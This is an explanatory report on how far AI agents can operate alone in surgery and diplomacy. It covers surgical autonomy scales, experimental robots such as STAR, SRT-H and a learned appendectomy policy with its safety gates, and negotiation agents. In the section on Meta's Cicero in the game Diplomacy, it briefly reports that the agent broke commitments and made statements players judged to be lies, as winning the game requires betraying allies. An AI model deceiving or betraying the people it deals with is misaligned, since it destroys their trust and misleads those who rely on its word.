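# Autonomous AI agents in surgery and diplomacy: what readiness would require

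## What it means for an AI agent to operate or negotiate on its own

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using software tools or a robot body, and adjusts its next action based on the results of the last. A robot that places a clip on an artery, detects that the clip has slipped and places another is an agent. So is a program that sends a proposal to a foreign ministry, reads the answer and revises the proposal. A chatbot that explains how surgeons remove a gallbladder is not an agent.

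Surgery and diplomacy are two of the hardest fields in which to let such agents work with little human direction, though in different ways. Hospitals can count deaths and complications, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear a surgical robot before its maker can sell it. Negotiations have no comparable measure of success, and historians may argue for decades about whether a treaty was good. No agency approves the software that a ministry uses to prepare for talks.

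The definition above is one of several in use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard one. They compare OpenAI's definition, which focuses on completing tasks ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which focuses on who controls the process (a language model directs its own steps and its own use of tools). A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, comes closest to the definition here: an agent perceives its surroundings, acts on them with some autonomy, uses tools and adapts. The loose vocabulary causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

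### Planning, deciding and executing

The word "autonomous" conflates three jobs: planning (working out the possible courses of action), deciding (choosing among them), and executing (carrying out the choice). In a robotic knee replacement, the software may plan by reading a scan and proposing where to cut. The surgeon may then decide, altering the proposal before accepting it, and the robot may execute by milling the bone. In an embassy, a program might instead decide which of several prepared offers to make next, and the ambassador would deliver it.

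Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that makes nearly the same division for medical equipment. It lists four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what happens. Monitoring should be a separate function because whoever watches the work is in a position to stop it.

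How much an AI agent does on its own is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So passing a test on a task does not by itself settle how much of that task people should hand over to an agent.

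### The scales for surgical robots

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machines to the levels of driving automation on which car regulation now relies. Medical robots had no comparable scale when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, built on that proposal to create the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), which define each level by who generates, selects, executes and monitors. LASR reserves level 0 for non-robotic equipment, so its levels for robots run from 1 to 5.

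| Level | Yang and colleagues, with an example | LASR, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot only follows the user's commands: a remote-controlled instrument arm | No robot at all: ordinary hand instruments |
| 1 | The robot guides or steadies a surgeon who keeps continuous control: software limits on where an instrument can go | The surgeon controls every movement directly: the da Vinci system |
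| 2 | The robot does a specific task that a person starts: the surgeon marks a line and the robot sews it | The robot runs a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects: AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | The robot generates strategies and a person selects or approves one: a powered leg prosthesis is the nearest example given | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient and executes the one the surgeon accepts: TSolution One, which mills bone |
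| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision: a "robotic resident" | The robot picks the plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish without help: no cleared device |
| 5 | The robot needs no human: a robotic surgeon, in 2017 still science fiction | The robot handles the whole procedure without prior approval: no cleared device |

At level 3 of LASR, the robot offers plans and the surgeon chooses or revises one. At level 4, the robot chooses the plan, the surgeon can only approve or reject it, and the robot must be able to complete the operation even if the surgeon never intervenes. Yang and colleagues thought that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be practising medicine as well as being a medical device.

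### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues used LASR to grade the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded every decision since January 2015 from two FDA databases. One covers the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the other covers De Novo requests, for devices with no such predecessor. They also searched the agency's register of device identifiers. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records, which one researcher screened by hand before reviewing 6,445 full reports. They included robots with a computer-controlled moving part that positioned or handled an invasive instrument, and excluded radiotherapy robots because they make no incision.

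That left 49 robots. Lee and colleagues put 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3, and none at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 do narrow jobs: one mills bone for knee and hip replacements, one positions needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles. Two of these first received clearance in 2011 and the third in 2015, so the move towards autonomy that the review describes since 2017 consists of new devices at level 2.

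Most of the autonomy in the sample is conventional control engineering. Very little is AI in the current sense, such as the control policies that researchers now train on recordings of surgeons. Makers had told the FDA about machine-learning features in only two of the 49 robots, and those features helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Clinical test data accompanied 19 of the robots (39%), including all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the phrase "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control, but that description does not fit very well when a robot mills a femur while the surgeon watches a monitor.

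These percentages are shares of robot models, not of operations. The da Vinci is only one of the 42 models, yet Nagy and Haidegger put its total by 2022 at over 10 million procedures, so the share of robotic operations under continuous human control is probably well above 86%. The count also stops in December 2023, but it seems that no system has reached the highest level since. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2017 scale, reports that none has and that AI in robotic surgery still serves mainly as an aid to clinicians.

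### Why one machine gets several ratings

In *Surgery 4.0*, by contrast, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) treat level 4 as having arrived years ago. They give that rating to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea as a programmed sequence. They give the same rating to robots that mill bone once a surgeon has validated the plan. They call the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician present.

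Cutting bone to a plan therefore has at least three ratings. Gumbs and colleagues rate it level 4, and Lee and colleagues rate it level 3. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts dental robots that drill the jaw to a preoperative plan, under a clinician's supervision, at level 2 of the 2017 scale. The machines are not identical, but in every case a person accepts a plan and a robot carries it out. Gumbs and colleagues grade execution, based on whether the machine or the hand alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues also grade planning and deciding. The milling robot reaches their level 3 because its software designs the procedure from the patient's anatomy, but goes no higher because the surgeon makes the choice. By their definitions, laser eye surgery would probably be level 2, because the surgeon supplies the parameters.

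Surgeons have long let machines cut with no hand on the tool, as Gumbs and colleagues say, but this is weak evidence about AI agents. In each of their surgical cases, a person had made the decisions beforehand, and the target was an eye docked to the machine, a bone or a point inside the skull, none of which shifts much during the procedure. The pacemaker does select its responses automatically, but from a very short list.

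Even a robot with no independence gets inconsistent grades. A surgeon steers every movement of the da Vinci, which makes it level 0 on the 2017 scale and level 1 on LASR. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* lists the da Vinci at level 0 when the FDA approved it in 2000 and at level 2 for tongue operations in 2005. Definitions also change when authors repeat them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, Petrella and Rizzo (2026) repeat Lee and colleagues' figures of 86% and 6%, but they describe level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, which none of the three cleared devices does.

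Levels of autonomy do not measure difficulty, so Nagy and Haidegger propose two more scales. One grades the surroundings, from a training model up to living tissue that moves and changes shape. The other grades the task, from moving pegs on a practice board up to stopping acute bleeding. On autonomy alone, a robot that moves pegs unaided ranks above one that helps a surgeon control a haemorrhage. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they write that risk is ultimately specific to the procedure. A claim that a system is "level 3" or "level 4" is therefore nearly uninformative unless one knows which jobs the machine does, on what task and in what surroundings.

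### Dividing up diplomatic work

Diplomats have no such scale in common use, but their work can be divided in much the same way. At a public session in February 2026, Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, divided it into four tasks (transcript in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, 2026). Research gathers past drafts, transcripts and biographies of the other negotiators. Analysis processes that material, for instance to find the parties' preferences and any gaps in the record. Strategising maps a route from a government's preferences to possible outcomes. Execution is the negotiation itself, during which the negotiator has to adapt. Posniak stressed that the tasks form a cycle, with each round of negotiation feeding new material back into research.

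Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, gave the same audience an example of most of these. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI needed the support of 193 countries, and a public consultation on it drew 55,000 comments. Her team used AI to integrate the comments, which is research. She would have liked to use it more for mapping where each country stood, which is analysis. When she noticed that Russia and the United Kingdom had taken the same position, she called the British and asked whether they were happy about that. The call was execution, and it depended on knowing that the British would find the match embarrassing.

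These tasks differ in how far they commit a government. A digest of 55,000 comments or a chart of national positions binds nobody, though an error in either can mislead everyone who later relies on it. A strategy commits a government internally once a minister adopts it, because it then becomes the negotiator's mandate, the limits a principal sets on what its agent may do, offer or concede. Execution commits the government to outsiders, because the other side may act on an offer, a concession or a signature as soon as they receive it. Even an informal hint changes what they expect to get.

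A surgeon can approve a plan for milling a femur because the femur will not respond to the plan the way a negotiating counterpart will. Posniak named three difficulties for AI in negotiation: the rules and institutions can change during the talks, the parties deceive one another, and success is hard to define. An agent that conducts a negotiation must therefore plan and decide afresh as it goes, so a minister's approval of the opening strategy covers much less of what the agent will later do than a surgeon's approval of a cutting plan.

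The framework of Feng and colleagues suits this work better than the surgical levels do, because it grades the role left to the user. An operator directs everything, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only in risky situations specified in advance, and an observer can only watch. A ministry could take different roles for different tasks, acting as an observer while an agent searches archives and as an operator for any message sent outside the ministry. Posniak's commitment was that "human authority has to remain central", above all in decisions of war and peace.

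### Why the stakes are high

Some acts in both fields are irreversible, such as cutting a bile duct or disclosing a concession to a rival government. The worst failures are also rare, so an agent could have an excellent average record and still carry an unacceptable risk of an error that kills a patient or turns a dispute into a war. The harm falls largely on people who did not choose the system. Patients consent to an operation but seldom pick the robot's software, and under anaesthetic they cannot object to what it does. Citizens bound by a treaty have even less say. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the safety report, states that safeguards for AI in general have reduced failure rates but remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses, and that human oversight becomes harder as systems become more autonomous.

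Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how severe its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. An operating domain is the set of stated conditions within which someone claims that the system is safe. These conditions specify which patients and procedures a surgical robot can handle, or which counterparts and subjects a negotiating agent can deal with. Assurance is the work of gathering and checking the evidence for that claim. Developers may present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people whom the system harms.

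## How far surgical robots have got towards operating alone

Research robots have come much closer to operating alone than the ones hospitals can buy. Laboratories have reported robots that stitched a pig's bowel, clipped and cut the tubes of a gallbladder, and removed a rabbit's appendix without a human moving the instruments. These operations all involve soft tissue, which is harder for a machine than bone because it changes shape whenever an instrument touches it. In a living body it also moves with each breath, so a plan made before the first cut soon goes out of date.

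Engineers have tried two ways around the problem. The older is to write the robot's plan and rules by hand and add sensors that track the tissue. The newer is to train a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A policy can learn from recordings of people doing the task (imitation learning) or from trial and error, usually in a simulator (reinforcement learning).

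### Stitching bowel to an engineered plan

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed by Axel Krieger and colleagues, is the best-known product of the older approach. It sews two ends of intestine together to form a join called an anastomosis. The task suits a robot because it consists of many nearly identical stitches whose spacing and depth can be measured afterwards.

STAR relied on a special endoscope (a camera passed into the body) that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light to pick out fluorescent markers on the tissue, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The software used these markers to plan where each stitch should go on the curved surface. A hand-written state machine, a program that steps through a fixed list of stages, then carried out the plan. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* notes that a person had to approve the plan before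 the robot sewed independently.

An early version of STAR had already joined pig intestine in living animals when the team published a keyhole version in 2022. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, describes the keyhole version as the most advanced preclinical example of surgical autonomy. In four pigs, it placed the needle more consistently than expert surgeons, with more even spacing and "bites" of tissue. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in later live tests STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, so about one in three needed another try. This is compatible with the comparison with surgeons, which concerns the stitches themselves rather than how many attempts they took.

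STAR's weakness was that it needed marked tissue, a tightly controlled setting and a predetermined plan. In Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Krieger compared it to a car that can only drive a carefully mapped route. A state machine can respond only to events that its programmers foresaw, but an operation on a living patient involves many unforeseen events.

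### Clipping and cutting the tubes of a gallbladder

Krieger's group then stopped using the markers and the hand-written plan. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a research version of the da Vinci robot by imitation to do part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. They published the work, *SRT-H* (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), in *Science Robotics* in July 2025.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must first close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. SRT-H does this in 17 steps, which *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists in its account of the training data. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts two clips near the bottom of the first tube and one at the top, and cuts it. It then clips and cuts the second tube in the same way. After every clip and cut, the instrument returns to a starting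 position so that a person can load a new clip or change the tool. The 17 steps are therefore one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns.

Long operations are hard to automate partly because a failure at any step can spoil the whole operation. A robot that performed each of 17 steps correctly 99% of the time, but could not recover from mistakes, would complete only about 84% of its operations. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists this compounding of errors as one of the main obstacles to autonomous surgery. The team accepted that small errors will happen and trained the robot to correct them.

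It does so with two policies, one above the other. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the sequence:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five most recent images from the endoscope.
2. It produces an instruction for the next step in ordinary words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction, such as one to move the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag that indicates whether a correction is needed.
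3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the instruction for the next step. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Because the robot's intermediate instructions are in words, a supervisor can read what it is about to attempt and override it by voice. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show a clip applier that approaches both tubes at once until the high-level policy redirects it to one, another that overshoots its target, and a gripper that misses the gallbladder on its first try.

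To teach these recoveries, the team had to record deliberate mistakes. The operator would put the instruments in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrate how to recover. Hansen and colleagues count more than 18,000 demonstrations in about 20 hours of recordings, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000 sequences and 17 hours. The team got this many from only 34 pig gallbladders by repeating each step many times on the same organ, using clips that did not latch and scissors that did not fully close. The recordings came from two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although some press accounts said the robot learned by watching surgeons.

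The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had never encountered, and it completed all 17 steps on each without human intervention. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, so the robot was making mistakes throughout and then repairing them. That figure is at least as informative as the perfect score, because eight organs are far too few to establish a low failure rate, for reasons explained in the section on testing.

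The high-level policy picked the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction does little harm while the gripper is moving through empty space, because the policy can choose again three seconds later. But it cannot undo a cut to the wrong tube, and the project page describes recovery only from "small, non-critical mistakes".

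In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved the instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but was nearly 41% slower. The researchers had again altered the tools so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs.

### What the gallbladder test left out

All the tissue in this test was ex vivo (removed from the animal), so it did not bleed or move with breathing. In one demonstration, the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the policy still worked although it had never been trained on tissue that looked like that. But dye on a surface does not well up from a torn vessel and hide the instruments, as real bleeding can.

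People had also done much of the difficult work beforehand. A gallbladder's duct and artery are buried in fat and connective tissue, and a surgeon must free them and identify each with certainty before clipping either. According to Hansen and colleagues, people did this dissection before making the training recordings. They also rejected about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched unusually, though a surgeon cannot exclude a patient for those reasons. For the recordings, a third robot arm held the organ almost upright, a custom rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the duct stopped bile from leaking. The test organs were presumably prepared similarly, and after the second cut somebody would still have had to peel the gallbladder off the liver and remove it.

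The wrist cameras are another obstacle. ZME Science reports that they were too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026), which tested a rival policy, excluded SRT-H's predecessor from a gallbladder dissection task because water or blood could damage its cameras. In that task, the rival policy only placed the instruments and made the cutting motion, without separating any tissue, so dissection remains largely undemonstrated for learned policies.

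Kim and colleagues describe SRT-H's autonomy as "step-level" in their abstract, which is about right. Krieger told the *Guardian* that it was "really a full procedure", and ZME Science put the system at level 4 of the autonomy scale. But under the LASR definitions, a level 4 robot must be able to finish the operation unaided, and SRT-H cannot load its own clips.

Later work from Johns Hopkins has tried to broaden the training data. Researchers can record a robot's exact movements in a laboratory, but regulation and manufacturers often prevent this in hospitals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SurgVIL* that a policy trained only on a phantom (an artificial organ) may work on that phantom but fail when the tissue looks different. They combined 700 recordings on a gallbladder phantom with 700 video clips of real pig tissue, and used software to estimate the scissors' movements from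 the video. The estimates were rough, with an average position error of 9.5 millimetres, but adding the videos substantially improved how well three kinds of policy transferred to real tissue. The tests included abnormal gallbladders, some with the duct and artery swapped and some not fully dissected. All the tests were still ex vivo, and the robot's only task was to cut a tube that had already been clipped.

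### Assisting in a live pig

In the same issue of *Science Robotics*, a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported testing a learned policy in live animals. The three tasks were pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. *MACAW* (2026), a paper on the robotic removal of damaged tissue, identifies the animals as pigs.

The Hong Kong team trained its policy through reinforcement learning in SurRoL, a simulator it had built, so it did not need thousands of human demonstrations. It then transferred the policy to a real surgical robot without further training. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes a pipeline that interprets the endoscope image, estimates depth and chooses the movement. A visual servoing controller then keeps adjusting the instrument according to what the camera shows. The system needs no markers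 and no sensors beyond the endoscope, which removes STAR's main limitation, and CUHK reports that it remained stable when the lighting and the look of the tissue changed.

Pulling tissue aside, fetching gauze and clipping a vessel are an assistant's jobs, and CUHK itself presents the robot as a possible "third hand" for the surgeon. A robot that misses while pulling tissue or fetching gauze can usually try again. Clipping a vessel is more serious, but none of the three tasks requires the robot to cut anything. CUHK's announcement shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in a living body, but it doesn't show how often, because it gives no number of attempts or failures.

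Operating on a living pig is still much harder than operating on an organ on a rack, and some parts of the body are harder than others. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomy will come late to chest surgery because the lungs move constantly, the organs shift, and the largest blood vessels are close by.

### Removing an appendix from live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul used a learned policy to control a pair of general-purpose robot arms in appendectomies on four live rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). The policy completed the operation in three of them. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a robotics company, as well as for Seoul National University or its hospital. The paper was written for a 2027 robotics conference that had not yet accepted it.

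The robot cut by electrosurgery, which uses an electric current to heat and divide tissue. Engineers had already automated electrosurgery by tracking markers on the tissue, but Yee and colleagues believe theirs is the first learned policy to trigger the current in a living animal.

Most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments, and hospitals keep only the video. The Seoul team clipped a small sensor unit to the shaft of each instrument, outside the body, to record how far the instrument had gone in, how it was tilted and rotated, and whether its jaws were open. The surgeon could therefore work as usual with ordinary tools, and the team recorded no demonstrations on the robot.

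On the first version of the unit, the depth reading lagged the tilt reading by 325 milliseconds, more than three steps for a policy that runs ten times a second. The team corrected each signal for its own delay. In simulation, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 81% of trials, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected recordings.

The team chose a policy by comparing 31 designs in a simulator rather than on animals. It had built the simulator from scans of a rabbit cadaver, and it ran 16 trials of each design. A trial counted as a safety violation if an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from the point where it entered the body, because a rigid shaft that pushes sideways there strains the abdominal wall.

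How closely a policy's outputs matched a human's recorded movements was a misleading measure here, although developers often use it to rank policies and it takes little computation. As the team let more of the image-processing network adapt during training, the match steadily improved, but violations rose from 6% of trials to 69%. Violations alone were no better a guide, since a policy that does nothing commits none. GR00T-H, a large general model for medical robotics that the team had adapted to the task, had few violations but never closed the jaws on tissue. The team therefore chose the design that most often lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the jaws without a violation. It did so in 81% of trials and had violations in the other 19%.

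The chosen design ran on the real arms with a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes without a violation. The researchers then retrained it from scratch on live animals.

The system learned from a surgeon's operations on four live rabbits, which produced 1,003 recordings. The team removed those with poor signals, missing labels or irrelevant content, leaving 849 recordings totalling 135 minutes. As with SRT-H, there were far more demonstrations than operations. On each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly with the current off and divided the appendix once, at the end, so the 849 recordings can contain at most four real cuts.

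All four test operations took place on one day, in animals that had not supplied any training data. The surgeon positioned the instruments, checked that their starting position was close to those in the recordings, and handed over control. The surgeon then pressed a key to tell the policy which of four phases it was in: approaching the appendix with the grasper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. This is shared autonomy, in which the machine makes the movements while a human makes some of the decisions. Yee and colleagues say they do not claim full autonomy.

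The policy could not simply switch on the current when its output called for it. A request had to pass five gates:

- The policy's signal had to exceed a set threshold.
- It had to make the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
- The electrosurgery system had to be armed.
- An interlock under the operator's control had to permit it.

The first two gates filter out brief or weak signals, and the third prevents the robot from firing with its jaws open. The surgeon still had to judge whether the jaws had closed on the appendix or on a loop of bowel next to it, which none of the automatic checks establishes.

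| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time the policy fired the current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest deviation at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None recorded |
| Starting readings within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | None recorded |

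In each of the three successes, the policy went from the first approach to the powered cut in one run, without the surgeon touching the instruments. The deviation at the entry point stayed far below the 5 millimetres at which the system would have stopped. In the second and third rabbits, the policy finished even though two of the six starting readings lay outside the range of the training recordings, which is mild evidence that it can tolerate new conditions.

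Two of the paper's other safety results deserve less weight. The jaws were closed whenever the current was on, but the third gate would have blocked the current otherwise, so this confirms that the gate worked and is only weak evidence about the policy. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible abnormality, but the surgeon had finished one of the operations by hand, so survival did not distinguish the robot's work from the human's.

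### Why the fourth operation failed

The policy never operated on the fourth rabbit. A robot arm can usually reach the same point with its joints in several different arrangements, much as a person can touch a table with the elbow high or low. At the hand-over, the left arm's joints were in an arrangement from which its controller could not work properly. A safety routine that monitors joint limits stopped the arm before any command from the policy reached the tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand.

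The learned policy scores three out of three if the failed attempt is excluded, because the fault lay in the arm's set-up and its controller. A hospital would care more about the whole system's score, which is three out of four because the surgeon had to take over once. The safety routine worked, but at the easiest possible moment, before the robot had hold of anything. An arm that stopped halfway through a powered cut would leave the surgeon with a much worse problem.

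The surgeon was choosing the phases because the phase predictor, a separate program meant to recognise them from the endoscope video, had already failed before the operations began. In the cadaver tests, it jumped to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds, and it was designed to move only forwards, so it could not correct the error. In the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon on 24.6% of the policy's steps, compared with about 25% expected from picking one of the four phases at random.

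Yee and colleagues attribute this to the endoscope used in the test operations, whose images differed from those on which the predictor had trained. In their simulations, the share of trials in which the policy reached the tissue and closed the instrument's jaws safely fell from 81% to 25% when the predictor's output replaced the correct phase. So the policy could move the instruments well enough once somebody had told it what to do next, but a large part of what a surgeon contributes is knowing when the grasp is secure and the cut can begin. SRT-H did make this decision for itself, with 97% accuracy, but on organs that people had prepared and held in place.

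The study also tested whether training on dead tissue carries over to live tissue, by comparing policies trained first on the cadaver recordings with policies trained from scratch. Once all the live recordings were available, the early training made almost no difference, and the team concluded that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. That may be right, but the comparison used recorded data, which the same study had found to be a poor guide to how a policy behaves in action. Nobody ran the two versions against each other in animals. If the conclusion holds, the 18,000 demonstrations behind SRT-H will be of limited help in preparing it to operate on living patients.

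There is little evidence in any case. The policy controlled the instruments in living animals for about 66 seconds in total, with the current on for 10.8 of them.

### Firsts in which a surgeon held the controls

Some other recent firsts in robotic surgery did not involve autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes gallbladder removals in live pigs by a teleoperated humanoid robot. Surgeons made all the decisions and moved a set of controllers, and the robot copied their movements. It carried out more of the gallbladder operation than SRT-H did, and in a living animal. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team is still reducing the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's. One of the project's future goals is an "autonomous surgical assistant", and the robot might also fetch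 tools or clean the operating room.

Surgeons controlled the robots in the first robotic cataract operations on patients, in 2025 and 2026. These operations are advances in precision and access, since a surgeon may one day operate from another city, but they are no evidence of whether a robot can operate alone.

Some headlines also overstate what the experiments showed. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* is about the Hong Kong experiment, which involved pigs and three assisting tasks, whereas "clinical" normally refers to patients. ZME Science reported in its headline that SRT-H had performed a full operation with no human help, although the article mentions the person who reloaded the clips.

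### Learned policies and human patients

The learned policies in these experiments operated on pigs, rabbits or organs from dead animals, whereas bone-milling robots and eye lasers already cut human tissue to a preset plan. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, the broadest survey of learned systems, systematically reviews studies from January 2015 to March 2026, including work on imitation learning. It describes the evidence as split between simulation benchmarks, demonstrations of single tasks and "limited clinical studies", which differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

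Surgeons who commented on SRT-H were interested but cautious. Nuha Yassin, who leads on robotic surgery at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, told reporters that researchers should carefully explore how the findings could carry over to a pilot with human patients. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, thought clinical use was still years away. The SRT-H team plans to add uncertainty estimates so that the robot can signal when uncertainty is high and a surgeon can step in.

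A policy for human patients would also need recordings of operations on people, and for that the Seoul sensor may matter more than the rabbit operations. In a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 that Yee and colleagues cite, surgeons did about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments. The team has so far used the sensor only on rabbits, but it clips onto hand-held instruments, so it could record operations done without a robot. Researchers would then not have to wait for robot makers to release their data.

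## How AI agents perform in negotiation and diplomatic judgement

Researchers can test a surgical robot on a dead pig, but they have no equivalent for a treaty negotiation, so they have tested AI agents on substitutes: a board game, bargaining over prices, simulated crises, and conversations in which a system tries to change someone's mind or settle a disagreement. Most of these substitutes have a score, such as territory held or money saved. Real diplomacy doesn't, and an agent can become very good at raising a score without becoming a good diplomat.

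### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

In the game of Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time. Promises are not binding, and a player needs allies to gain ground but usually has to betray them to win.

In 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that played the game in ordinary English. It joined a planner, which chose the moves, to a language model, which did the talking:

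1. From the board and the messages so far, Cicero predicted the orders that each player was likely to give.
2. The planner searched for orders that would do well against those predictions.
3. The language model wrote messages that fitted the orders planned for Cicero and for the player it was addressing.
4. Filters discarded messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's position.

Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But these results did not show whether it won by talking or by planning. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines that question.

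The researchers first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than random messages copied from old games, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

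The team then ran 24 games between Cicero and 69 people. Before each round of talks, the human players wrote down the orders they intended to give. A persuasion attempt counted as successful if the recipient then gave an order that the sender had suggested and that was not in their original plan. Cicero's attempts on humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half the 21.1% rate between humans.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. But copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good. Cicero played better than the humans, but by less than its 20 wins suggest.

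Distrust may explain part of the gap in persuasion. The players knew that a machine was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually identify it. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans, although an automatic check found that Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as humans did with one another. The check was crude, and about half of its flags were false alarms. But if the pattern is real, an honest agent may still persuade poorly because people expect it to lie, and a ministry's agent could have the same problem.

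The game also differs from diplomacy in ways that favour a planner. Every player sees the same board, chooses from a fixed set of legal orders and knows what counts as winning. Real negotiators argue over what belongs on the agenda, and they have to deal with each other again after the talks. Cicero's developers could let a planner practise on as many simulated games as they liked, and it is hard to see how anyone would build a comparable simulator for treaty talks.

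### Bargaining over prices and terms

Negotiation researchers distinguish distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from integrative bargaining, in which both can gain by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Haggling over a used chair is distributive. Most treaty talks are at least partly integrative, because one government may care more about inspections and the other more about deadlines.

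*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a negotiation competition run from MIT. The competition recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The competition produced about 120,000 negotiations.

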